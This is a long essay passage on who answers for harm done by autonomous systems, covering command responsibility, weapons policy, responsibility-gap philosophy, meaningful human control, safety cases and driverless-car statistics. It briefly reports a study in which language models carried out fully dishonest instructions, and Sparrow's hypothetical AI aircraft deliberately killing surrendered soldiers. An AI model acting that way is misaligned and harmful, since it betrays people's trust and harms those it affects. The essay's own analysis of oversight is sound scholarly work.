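Armies have long judged people for violence they neither committed nor watched. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, while his troops massacred civilians and prisoners. An American military commission tried him for failing to control his men, so it did not need to find that he had ordered the killings. Yamashita answered that he had not known of them and that the American advance had cut his communications. The commission sentenced him to death, and the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in February 1946. In a dissent, Justice Frank Murphy objected that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his army and had then convicted him for lacking it. On this view, Yamashita had the authority of his rank but could not use it.

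Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, now sets conditions that answer much of Murphy's objection. A commander can be held responsible only if they had effective control of the forces that committed the crimes. A military commander must also have known about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known. The test is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crimes. In both cases, the superior must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for prosecution.

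Whether a commander took the measures available to him can decide a case. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not allowed for how little a commander could do to investigate his troops from another country. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also limited commanders' liability in 2003, when it held that a commander was not criminally liable for failing to punish crimes committed before he took over.

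These conditions suit overseers of machines fairly well. Under the effective control requirement, a "system owner" who can only write memos would not be liable. The knowledge test protects a misled director unless there were signs she should have noticed, and the reasonable measures test lets her defend herself by showing what she did about them. As criminal law, though, the doctrine transfers only partly, because Article 28 makes commanders answer for crimes their subordinates commit, and a machine has no intentions and commits no crimes. If an autonomous gun fires on an ambulance because of a sensor fault, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent, even if he was careless in approving the gun. A court could still convict him for his own conduct if he used the gun knowing that it could not tell ambulances from lorries, but ordinary carelessness about the evidence would be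 much harder to prosecute.

Soldiers who commit atrocities have often committed smaller abuses first, which can warn their commander. A machine may give no such warning before it fails in a new way, such as the first time it operates in fog or after a software update that makes its past record irrelevant. The overseer also can't punish a machine to deter others, but can withdraw it, have the fault traced and warn everyone else who runs the same software. Those steps would be a sensible reading of "necessary and reasonable measures" for machines.

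### Dogs and their handlers

Since machines cannot commit crimes, some writers prefer to compare them with animals. Deane Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* likens a person who uses an autonomous weapon to a dog's owner or handler. The handler does not choose the dog's every movement and may be surprised by what it does, yet nobody thinks a bite creates an accountability gap. Investigators may also question the trainer or even the breeder. If the authorities destroy the dog, they do it to protect the public, not to punish the dog.

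A training card from British defence researchers, *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, extends the comparison with a case in which a neighbour asks you to look after a dog you barely know and leaves a note about its food and favourite toy. If the dog bites a postman, you have to answer for it because you were in charge, but the neighbour shares the accountability if the note didn't mention that the dog hates postmen. The director's successor is in much the same position as you, and so is a director whose developer left out the failed tests. The card also compares a system's limits to a walled yard or a lead, which the handler can shorten when conditions change.

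The analogy shows that we can put someone in charge of a thing that acts by itself, but it shows less about how well that person can do the job. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what an untrained one will do. A handler usually has one dog in sight, while an operator may run a thousand copies of the same program, all with the same fault. An update can also change a program's behavior overnight, which doesn't happen with dogs. When we say the owner is accountable for a bite, we often mean only that the owner must pay, which many legal systems require even of a careful owner. The card's claim that accountability is never an issue does not distinguish payment from blame. Payment is easy to assign in advance, but whether a careful handler deserves blame for a bite nobody could have foreseen is the problem philosophers call the responsibility gap.

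### Judgement before a weapon reaches the field

The United States formally counts the decision to deploy a weapon as part of human control over it. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy dates from 2012, and its January 2023 revision was still current in 2026. The government has explained that "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the setting and does not require manual control. The judgement can concern how, when, where and why people will use the weapon, including whether they can use it lawfully.

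Some of that judgement therefore belongs to officials away from the battlefield. Three senior officials must approve any weapon that the review covers before formal development begins, and again before fielding, when the head of acquisition replaces the head of research in the group. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get the operator's input. If its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but a law for the 2026 financial year requires the department to tell Congress of any waiver.

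The arrangement gives real authority to named people, which most companies can't show they have done. It also divides knowledge between the officials in Washington, who have read the test results but know nothing about the village where a unit will use the weapon in two years' time, and the commander there, who knows the village but may never have seen the results. The directive is meant to connect them through training and through displays that operators can understand. If either fails, each side can say that the other made the decision that mattered. Three people approving together may also rely on one another, as the port's manager and director did.

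Other countries must review weapons too. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United Kingdom published its review process in 2016, and in 2024 it committed to adapting its reviews to weapons that use AI.

### Does existing law leave a gap?

Britain has argued that existing rules are enough. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, quoted in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, the government said it saw "no gap" in the application of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, to autonomy in weapons. That law already governs how states develop, buy and use weapons, whatever the technology. In September 2025, 42 states declared a set of draft rules ready for negotiation, but Britain did not join them (Moyes, 2025, *UK stays mute as France, Germany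 and 40 more states agree*).

Supporters of a treaty make two different arguments, one about the weapons and one about people. At a meeting reported by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, a speaker named Docherty said that machines lack the judgement to apply the law's core principles of telling civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and taking precautions. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the main campaign for a ban, holds that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users need a working understanding of the system to have that control.

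The British position seems right but incomplete. A commander who attacks with an autonomous weapon is bound by the same duties as one who attacks with artillery. But the law can apply without settling how much testing is enough, how large an area a weapon may search, or for how long. Those details would determine whether the commander's reliance on the weapon was reasonable. The British statement also does not resolve the ambulance case, where the law applies to everyone involved but a prosecutor may still have no crime to charge. A treaty could set limits on testing and searches, but states would have to add criminal liability for careless approval separately.

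In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for an instrument. Under these elements, control and human judgement are necessary, and people may exercise control directly or indirectly, through measures before or during a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft or a stronger version. So even campaigners for binding rules supported a text that counts some decisions before deployment as control.

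In November, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus, met in Geneva. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The conference president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, but it would not bind the United States or Russia, whose officials would go on approving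 autonomous weapons under national rules that they can waive or rewrite.

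## Can anyone be blamed for harm that nobody controlled or foresaw?

Blame was easy to place after vehicle 17's accident, because the maintenance manager had cut the cleaning. Suppose instead that everybody at the port does their job properly. In the fourteenth month, on a dry afternoon, a fitter carries a sheet of polished steel over a marked crossing, where the vehicles give way to anyone they detect. He happens to tilt it so that vehicle 31's cameras pick up a reflection of empty lane and its laser and radar signals bounce off to one side. The vehicle drives on and breaks his arm. Its cameras were clean. The developer had tested it at thousands of crossings, the inspection firm had checked those tests, and the director had questioned both before she signed. Nobody had thought of a mirror, and the controllers had less than a second to react.

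Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case in which a system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for moral blame. The argument that the fitter's injury is such a case has three premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. No person had that control or foresight over vehicle 31's failure to stop.
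3. The vehicle itself cannot deserve blame.

If all three are true, nobody deserves blame for the broken arm. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces the control and knowledge conditions back to Aristotle, and notes that ignorance does not excuse people who are ignorant through their own negligence. So the argument does not help the maintenance manager, because it applies only to people who were careful.

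### Machines that learn and machines that choose

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). On his account, a machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines an improved version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and then gallops into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designers cannot simply remove them.

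This fits machines that keep learning in use better than it fits the port's vehicles, whose software stays fixed between approved updates. Matthias also says little about whoever chose to deploy the machine, because he thinks most citizens would not accept doing without such systems in medicine or traffic control. That reason is weaker for the port, which could have kept its tractors.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime. He argues that programmers who warned the buyer that the weapon might choose wrong targets have met their obligation, and that blaming them for its later choices would be like blaming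 parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander took a risk by sending the weapon, much as an artillery officer does, but it becomes less fair to hold him responsible as the weapon does more of the choosing. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

Matthias wanted society to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because he thinks a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death. He accepts that nobody may be to blame for an occasional accident, but objects to weapons that would typically kill without anyone being responsible.

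Sparrow's argument depends on the machine having ends of its own, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that can go astray. Vehicle 31 had no ends of its own either, so the port director looks more like the artillery officer. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, objects that a machine with the knowledge and reasons Sparrow describes would seem as responsible as a human in the same role. Sparrow's answer is that a machine can fall between an ordinary weapon and a responsible person, much like a child soldier, who makes real decisions without understanding them well enough to deserve punishment. But most of us readily blame the adults who send children to fight, even if those adults did not choose each victim. The comparison therefore gives some support to blaming whoever deploys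 the weapon.

### Why careful people lack control and foresight

Burton and colleagues place the responsibility gap beside two others. One is the semantic gap, the difference between what people want from a system and the explicit specification that engineers build it from. The port wants its vehicles to give way to people, but somebody has to turn that wish into requirements about sensor readings, and nobody's requirements covered a man behind a mirror. Training the software on examples moves the problem, since the developer must then show that the vehicle has learnt what everyone meant. Burton and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the probability is 26%, and the network gives a road sign a higher one.

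In a liability gap, the injured person bears the loss because nobody can be made to pay. This can happen without a responsibility gap, for example if a careless company goes bankrupt. Conversely, a well-designed compensation scheme could pay the fitter even if nobody deserves blame.

According to Burton and colleagues, all three gaps have the same causes: surroundings too varied to specify, a system too complex to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. An operator can reduce each cause. The port could ban uncovered steel from the crossings, add a pressure mat that detects footsteps without relying on the vehicle's sensors, or have a controller approve each crossing. These measures take money or time, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge that restricting a system reduces what it can do. But because the port could take them, the size of the gap there is partly a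 choice, as is the loss of direct control.

They also suggest narrowing it during design, using a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A team of engineers, lawyers and people who know the site would work through borderline situations, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle, and adjust their judgements and principles until the two agree. This would give the developer a clearer idea of what the vehicle should do, but Burton and colleagues say it does not settle responsibility for what happens after the design stage. It also would not have helped the fitter unless someone on the team had thought of mirrors.

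### Blaming the decision to deploy

The director may well have foreseen that a vehicle would hit someone, even though nobody foresaw that it would be a fitter carrying a mirror. Suppose the test report estimated that a vehicle would fail to detect a person once in a million encounters, and the fleet has 200,000 encounters a year. She should expect one failure every five years on average. If failures occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%, so she could be fairly sure that someone would be hit.

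Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well lifts perform does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no error, and so cannot help decide who is responsible. This seems too quick. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred cannot tell which patient will die, but still has to justify operating. For people who oversee a system through assurance, such statistics are often the main thing they know about its future behaviour. Porter reports that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar objection to Sparrow, arguing that a commander who cannot control the harm still controls the risk of it.

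Porter's own argument begins with a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car or notice a child, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink and then to drive. She thinks delegating to an autonomous system is similar. People who authorise a substitute to act for them have to answer for what it does as if they had done it themselves. She applies this to the person who starts the system, the regulators who approve it for that use and the engineers who set its limits. At the port, the director, the regulator and the developer would all have to answer for the fitter's arm, however careful they had been.

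The director has to answer for the harm, but in Porter's view whether she deserves blame depends on her answers. She is to blame if she was negligent, or if she considered only the size of the risk and ignored whether it was fair, for instance whether the people exposed to it gained anything. Even if she did neither, she is to blame if the purpose of the fleet did not justify the risk. She has a good defence if the vehicles injure fewer people than the tractors did, but if they only save wages, she may be to blame by Porter's test despite all the testing she did.

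That last condition is hard to accept. A careful motorist driving to the cinema also puts strangers at risk for an evening out, and few people would blame her for a collision she could not avoid. Porter replies that delegation adds risks, because the machine may cause harms that a human would not have caused, in unexpected ways and with nobody able to step in. This is a reason to ask more of the director before she approves the fleet, but it does not explain why a fleet that is safer than the tractors would need a nobler purpose than theirs. The drunk driver is also an imperfect comparison, since driving drunk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, while approving a well-tested fleet may not be.

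Porter's claim that the director must answer for the injury is easier to defend, and it doesn't depend on the claim about blame. It also deals fairly well with luck. A second port might have approved the same fleet on the same evidence, but no fitter there ever carried polished steel over a crossing. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, Porter holds that the unlucky director is no more blameworthy than the lucky one, but is to blame for more things. If that is right, a regulator should examine some approvals that have not led to an accident, because they may be as bad as those that have.

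### Is there really a gap?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks those who believe in such gaps to say exactly when one occurs. He imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle that she cannot control or predict, without trying to anticipate the risks. If it injures a bystander, she is obviously to blame, and the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her. The same is true if she knew the risk was high or wanted someone to get hurt. A gap can therefore arise only where people took proper care. But we don't blame careful people for accidents with ordinary machines either, such as when a well-maintained crane drops a container because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. Königs therefore asks for an example of conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage but not if an autonomous one did, and he doesn't think anyone has provided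 one.

The mirror case shows what people may be worried about, though it does not exactly meet his challenge. A human driver would probably have noticed the fitter's boots under the steel and his fingers around its edge, and we would blame a driver who hit him because she wasn't looking. Himmelreich similarly defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a person who had done the same thing would be. Königs objects that this depends on which person we imagine. A driver reading her phone would be to blame, but one fooled by the same reflection would not.

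Königs is right about that, but the port did replace human drivers, who were usually but not always attentive. When a driver hit somebody, there was often a person to blame. Now there is less often someone to blame, but there may also be fewer injuries. Anyone who thinks this is a bad exchange has to explain why having someone to blame matters more than preventing injuries. I suspect most mechanics would prefer the safer yard.

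Königs also argues that we need not worry much about responsibility gaps even if they exist. Part of the worry is that gaps would encourage harmful behaviour, but careless people remain blameworthy, so the director still has that reason to take care. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree largely about the word "gap". Königs says that if it means a problematic absence of responsibility, his claim is that there are no gaps.

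Daniel Tigard rejects the gap more directly in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, where he describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. Holding someone or something responsible can include demanding better behaviour in future. At the port, the regulator could make the developer retrain the software on reflective surfaces and test it again. That would protect future fitters, but the fitter who was harmed may feel that it avoids the question of who is to blame.

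He may also want things other than blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes four kinds of gap. In one, nobody is to blame. In the other three, the people involved cannot explain a decision, public bodies give citizens no explanation, or nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The port and its regulator can do something about those three even if nobody deserves blame for the fitter's arm.

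### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers accept that nobody is at fault in such cases and propose that somebody take responsibility anyway. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest a "blank check", in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This responsibility would be a burden that comes with the prestige of high office. The port's chief executive might sign a blank check for the fleet without ever having seen a test report.

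Agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If you confess to a theft that your friend committed, the police may charge you, but you didn't steal anything. A company could also pay somebody to sign, and so arrange its moral crumple zone in advance. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility just by saying so, as they can give consent. His answer avoids some of these problems. He rejects the idea that a commander can make herself liable to blame and punishment in this way, but argues that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, even after it has happened. If the director told the fitter that she would answer for his injury, he would be entitled to an explanation from her in particular, and she could not refer him to the developer's helpline instead.

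Kiener's proposal leaves open who ought to take responsibility. Trystan Goetze argues that some people are too closely involved with a system to treat its harms as no concern of theirs, just as parents are when their child breaks a neighbour's window. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) summarises this view as vicarious responsibility through "moral entanglement". Bernard Williams had earlier described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console the driver, but we would think less of him if he seemed untroubled. By this standard, the director and the developer's engineers owe the fitter more than a bystander does, and the chief executive's hired signatory owes him rather little.

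None of this refutes the argument for a responsibility gap, since it concedes that nobody deserves blame.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what people must arrange beforehand to keep a system under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that people can have this kind of control without operating the system. This control has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who can exert control over it and bears moral responsibility for what it does. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) add in *Let Me Take Over* that this person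 must be aware of the responsibility and accept it.

The tracking condition concerns how a system behaves across the whole range of situations it may meet. Vehicle 31 should have stopped for the fitter and did not, but one failure in a million encounters is compatible with tracking people's safety very well. No controller can see how well a vehicle does this across all those situations by watching a screen. The director needs testing and analysis to find out, so in her case the tracking condition depends on assurance.

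The reasons may also conflict, so somebody has to decide in advance which should take priority. Calvert distinguishes proximal reasons, such as a driver's reasons for a particular manoeuvre, from the distal reasons of designers, regulators and society. A vehicle that hurries over a crossing because a controller has marked its container as urgent responds to the controller's reason but not the regulator's.

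Tracing is harder when an overseer relies on other people's evidence. The director has the authority and knows that others will hold her responsible, but she may understand the fleet only through a four-page summary. The engineer who understands its perception software may never have thought about what fitters carry. If each of them has only half of what the tracing condition requires, the fleet's actions do not trace back to anyone who has all of it, even if the organisation chart looks complete. The director needs to know what the vehicles cannot detect, roughly how often they fail, and which changes at the port would make the evidence out of date, but she doesn't need to understand the neural network. If she knows these things and can act on them, she can plausibly meet the condition without controlling any of the vehicles.

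Methnani and colleagues recommend letting people take back parts of a task as conditions change. On days when contractors are moving steel, for example, a controller could approve each crossing by hand, provided the vehicles wait for the decision. This would strengthen control where the evidence is weakest. Even so, a director can have meaningful control of a fleet, as she did or nearly did on the afternoon of the mirror, without being to blame for everything it does.

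### Whom people blame, and what they do when they delegate

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, one as the main driver and the other able to override it. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might hold manufacturers less responsible than they should, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving courts to set the standard.

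The experiment gives investigators a reason to check their own first impressions, but it cannot show that the human drivers deserved more blame. Participants may have treated the same mistake differently for no good reason, in which case the drivers did not deserve more blame. Or they may have had a good reason, since a human can pay attention and a machine has no duty to. To decide between these, we need an argument about what the human and the machine each owed the pedestrian, which a larger sample would not supply.

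Such research also bears on the third premise. *The Accountability Horizon* cites Noh's evidence that laypeople spread responsibility across networks of humans and machines. Matthias appealed to "our sense of justice" when he argued that nobody could fairly take responsibility, so it matters if fewer people share that sense than he supposed. But a widely shared view can be mistaken, so this evidence doesn't show that machines deserve blame.

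Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to see how people behave when a machine acts for them. The tasks rewarded cheating, including one in which people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about three-quarters when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, and 12% to 16% when they only had to set the machine's goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. Later studies used large language models, which carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did.

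These participants were playing for small sums, and a port director who cheats on safety has much more to lose. The study also measured dishonesty, not carelessness about injuries. But it gives us reason to be suspicious when somebody says that nobody chose the harm. The people who turned the dial towards profit never told the machine to lie, yet they could clearly see what it was likely to do. Suppose a port asks its developer for as many containers an hour as possible and leaves the software to determine how close to pass a pedestrian. If the director later says that she never approved a distance of 40 centimetres, an investigator should ask why she didn't set a minimum distance.

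## What evidence justifies letting a system run on its own?

A minimum passing distance protects the port's workers only if the vehicles keep to it, so the director needs good reason to believe they will before she lets them move. A test report gives her only part of that reason. It records how some vehicles behaved on certain days, and she still has to work out what that implies for her own yard. Suppose she refuses to sign until the developer and the port's engineers have written a safety case. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system and its surroundings, evidence such as measurements and experiments, and an argument that leads from the evidence to one main claim.

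### A safety case for the port

The main claim is that the 40 vehicles are acceptably safe for carrying containers between the quay and the stacks, inside the fence, at up to 25 kilometres an hour. "Acceptably safe" needs a number, or nobody could show that the claim was false. The port's tractors used to injure four people a year, so the director sets a limit of one injury a year and requires that no group of workers be worse off than before.

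The engineers define the operating domain as conditions that somebody can check. Visibility must be at least 50 metres, a cleaner must wash the cameras every day, and pedestrians may enter the lanes only at marked crossings. Then the engineers list the hazards and make a smaller claim about each.

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle fails to detect a person | It misses at most one person in a million encounters | Staged crossings with dummies, simulation |
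| A vehicle detects a person but stops too late | It stops within ten metres from full speed | Brake tests with a full container |
| A vehicle leaves its lanes | A separate navigation unit cuts the power | Analysis of the unit's software, 200 forced departures |
| A vehicle halts somewhere dangerous | It clears rail crossings and cranes before it stops | Faults injected at every crossing |
| Dirt blinds the cameras | The vehicle stops when image quality falls below a tested limit | Tests with salt on the lenses |

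The engineers estimate that the remaining risk is one injury every two years. Failures to detect people account for one injury every five years, less than half of the total. The director accepts this risk in writing. The last page lists the conditions under which she would withdraw her approval: a change to the site or the software that nobody has assessed, a week without proper cleaning, or more failures to detect people than the estimate allows.

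### How a reviewer attacks it

The inspection firm's reviewer starts with the brakes, because she can check them with arithmetic. A vehicle's stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 25 kilometres an hour, or 6.9 metres a second, a vehicle that reacts in a quarter of a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in 9.8 metres. The developer measured this on dry concrete. If rain cuts the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 13.8 metres and the claim is false in wet weather. The port can make the claim true again by limiting the vehicles to 20 kilometres an hour in the rain, which shortens the stopping distance to 9.1 metres.

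Next she checks the assumption that people cross only at the marked places. The canteen is on the far side of lane six, and in an hour she counts eleven people taking the short cut. Then she asks where the figure of one miss in a million came from. The developer staged 4,000 encounters and simulated the rest, with clean lenses. Simulation can make a machine look more reliable than it is. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on physical hardware exposed gaps.

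Finally, she challenges the developer's reasoning. The developer multiplied the failure rates of the cameras, the laser and the radar as if each failed independently, so she asks what could make all three fail at once. This question is the most likely to lead her to think of a sheet of polished steel, though she still may not.

In a 2023 paper, Simon Burton, first author of *Mind the Gaps*, and Benjamin Herd sorted the uncertainty in safety cases for machine learning along similar lines. They separated the context that a developer asserts, the evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claim. At the port, these are the short cut, the clean lenses and the multiplication. Burton and Herd trace the uncertainty to the complexity of both the task and the trained model, so a better model would remove only some of it. They expect developers to keep reducing the rest after deployment.

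Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to be "indefeasible", meaning roughly that no further information would overturn it. The port's case is far from meeting that standard. It is still much more useful to the director than the test report was, because the reviewer could find the weak claims and say what would fix them.

### What the standards add

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, requires a safety case and gives developers long lists of hazards and pitfalls to address or justify leaving out. The lists help because a reviewer who relies on her own imagination will miss things. The standard does not set a pass mark. McDermid and colleagues observe that such standards generally set goals and describe assessment methods only in broad terms.

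McDermid's group at York has published two step-by-step methods. One of them, SACE, covers a whole autonomous system in eight phases. The first three define where the system will work (its operating domain), find hazardous scenarios there and describe how it should stay safe. Engineers then derive safety requirements, check the design against them, and plan for failures. The seventh phase deals with a system that has left its operating domain, because McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that it never will. At the port, someone would have to decide what a vehicle halfway along the quay should do if fog cuts visibility to 30 metres.

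AMLAS, the other method, covers the parts that learn from data. Its six phases cover each part's role in the system, its requirements, its training data, its training, tests on data that the developers kept out of training, and checks on the hardware that will run it. The third phase would have exposed one of the port's problems early. In that phase, developers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and a set of lightly soiled images is not complete for a yard beside the sea. Other engineers have used AMLAS on an emergency braking system meant to protect pedestrians.

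Regulators ask for similar evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, aviation and workplace safety. The participants wanted developers to state their assumptions, cover fallback modes as well as normal running, allow for foreseeable misuse, and show that operators can step in when needed. They also wanted tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other, and more evidence for more complex robots.

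None of this tells the director how much evidence is enough. McDermid and colleagues admit that their methods are not precise about it either.

### How much driving would prove it?

The simplest evidence would be a long record of running without harm. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock worked out how long the record would have to be for driverless cars. If a fleet kills someone with probability F in any one mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than F, the fleet must drive so far that a fleet with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

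(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ F

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a lower death rate, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109, where −ln(0.05) is about 2.996). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

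That requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Measuring a lower death rate just as precisely would take even longer. Injury rates can be tested in far fewer miles because injuries are more common. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

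The port has the same problem on a smaller scale. Supporting its claim of one miss in a million encounters by observation alone would require three million encounters without a miss, which would take 15 years at the fleet's rate of 200,000 a year.

These calculations also assume that nothing changes while the miles accumulate. A safety researcher writing to an engineers' mailing list (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) still finds them useful, because they show how overoptimistic a claim is even in the best conditions. In practice, developers change the software often. A strict statistician would restart the count after every update, though a lenient one would keep every mile. To keep the old miles, a developer has to show what the update changed and rerun the relevant tests. New surroundings also weaken the evidence. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles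 on the roads its cars use in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Its present cities get little snow, so its record there provides very little evidence of how its cars would perform in a Chicago winter.

The same researcher objects that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only how far it has driven. Engineers have already taken precautions, which should also count as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate how much difference this can make. If we know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. If careful design and analysis had already made engineers 95% confident that it contained no serious faults, the same record would make another 10n hours without failure likely. Engineers can then approve the system for a short period and use its record from that period to support approval for the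 next.

At the port, 40 vehicles working 20 hours a day run for 292,000 vehicle-hours a year. Under the tenfold rule, a failure-free trial of 29,200 hours would support the first year, and the whole fleet could complete it in 37 days. But the rule applies only if the engineers can justify their 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can do so for a trained neural network, because traditional assurance depends on understanding why a component works, and nobody understands these networks well enough.

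### What driverless fleets had shown by late 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they have not met the requirement of zero deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

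Waymo has plenty of evidence on injuries. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58). The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require the company to file, and anyone can download the data.

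An outside check found a smaller benefit. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covers 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counted every crash that a driver would normally report to the police and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right, but anyone who quotes one should make clear which it is.

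Comparisons between the crash records of Waymo's cars and human drivers have limits. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped. The comparisons are with all human drivers, including drunk ones, and Waymo pools results from many software versions because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough in a safety case before each release. It does not offer the crash figures as proof of this, but uses them afterwards to check whether the judgement was sound.

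Tesla's record is harder to interpret. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports that its robotaxis had 14 crashes in roughly their first 800,000 paid miles, or one every 57,000 miles by Electrek's estimate. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's more favorable figure from July. "Notable" is Tesla's word, and 380,000 miles is a short distance. At Waymo's benchmark for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none 29% of the time.

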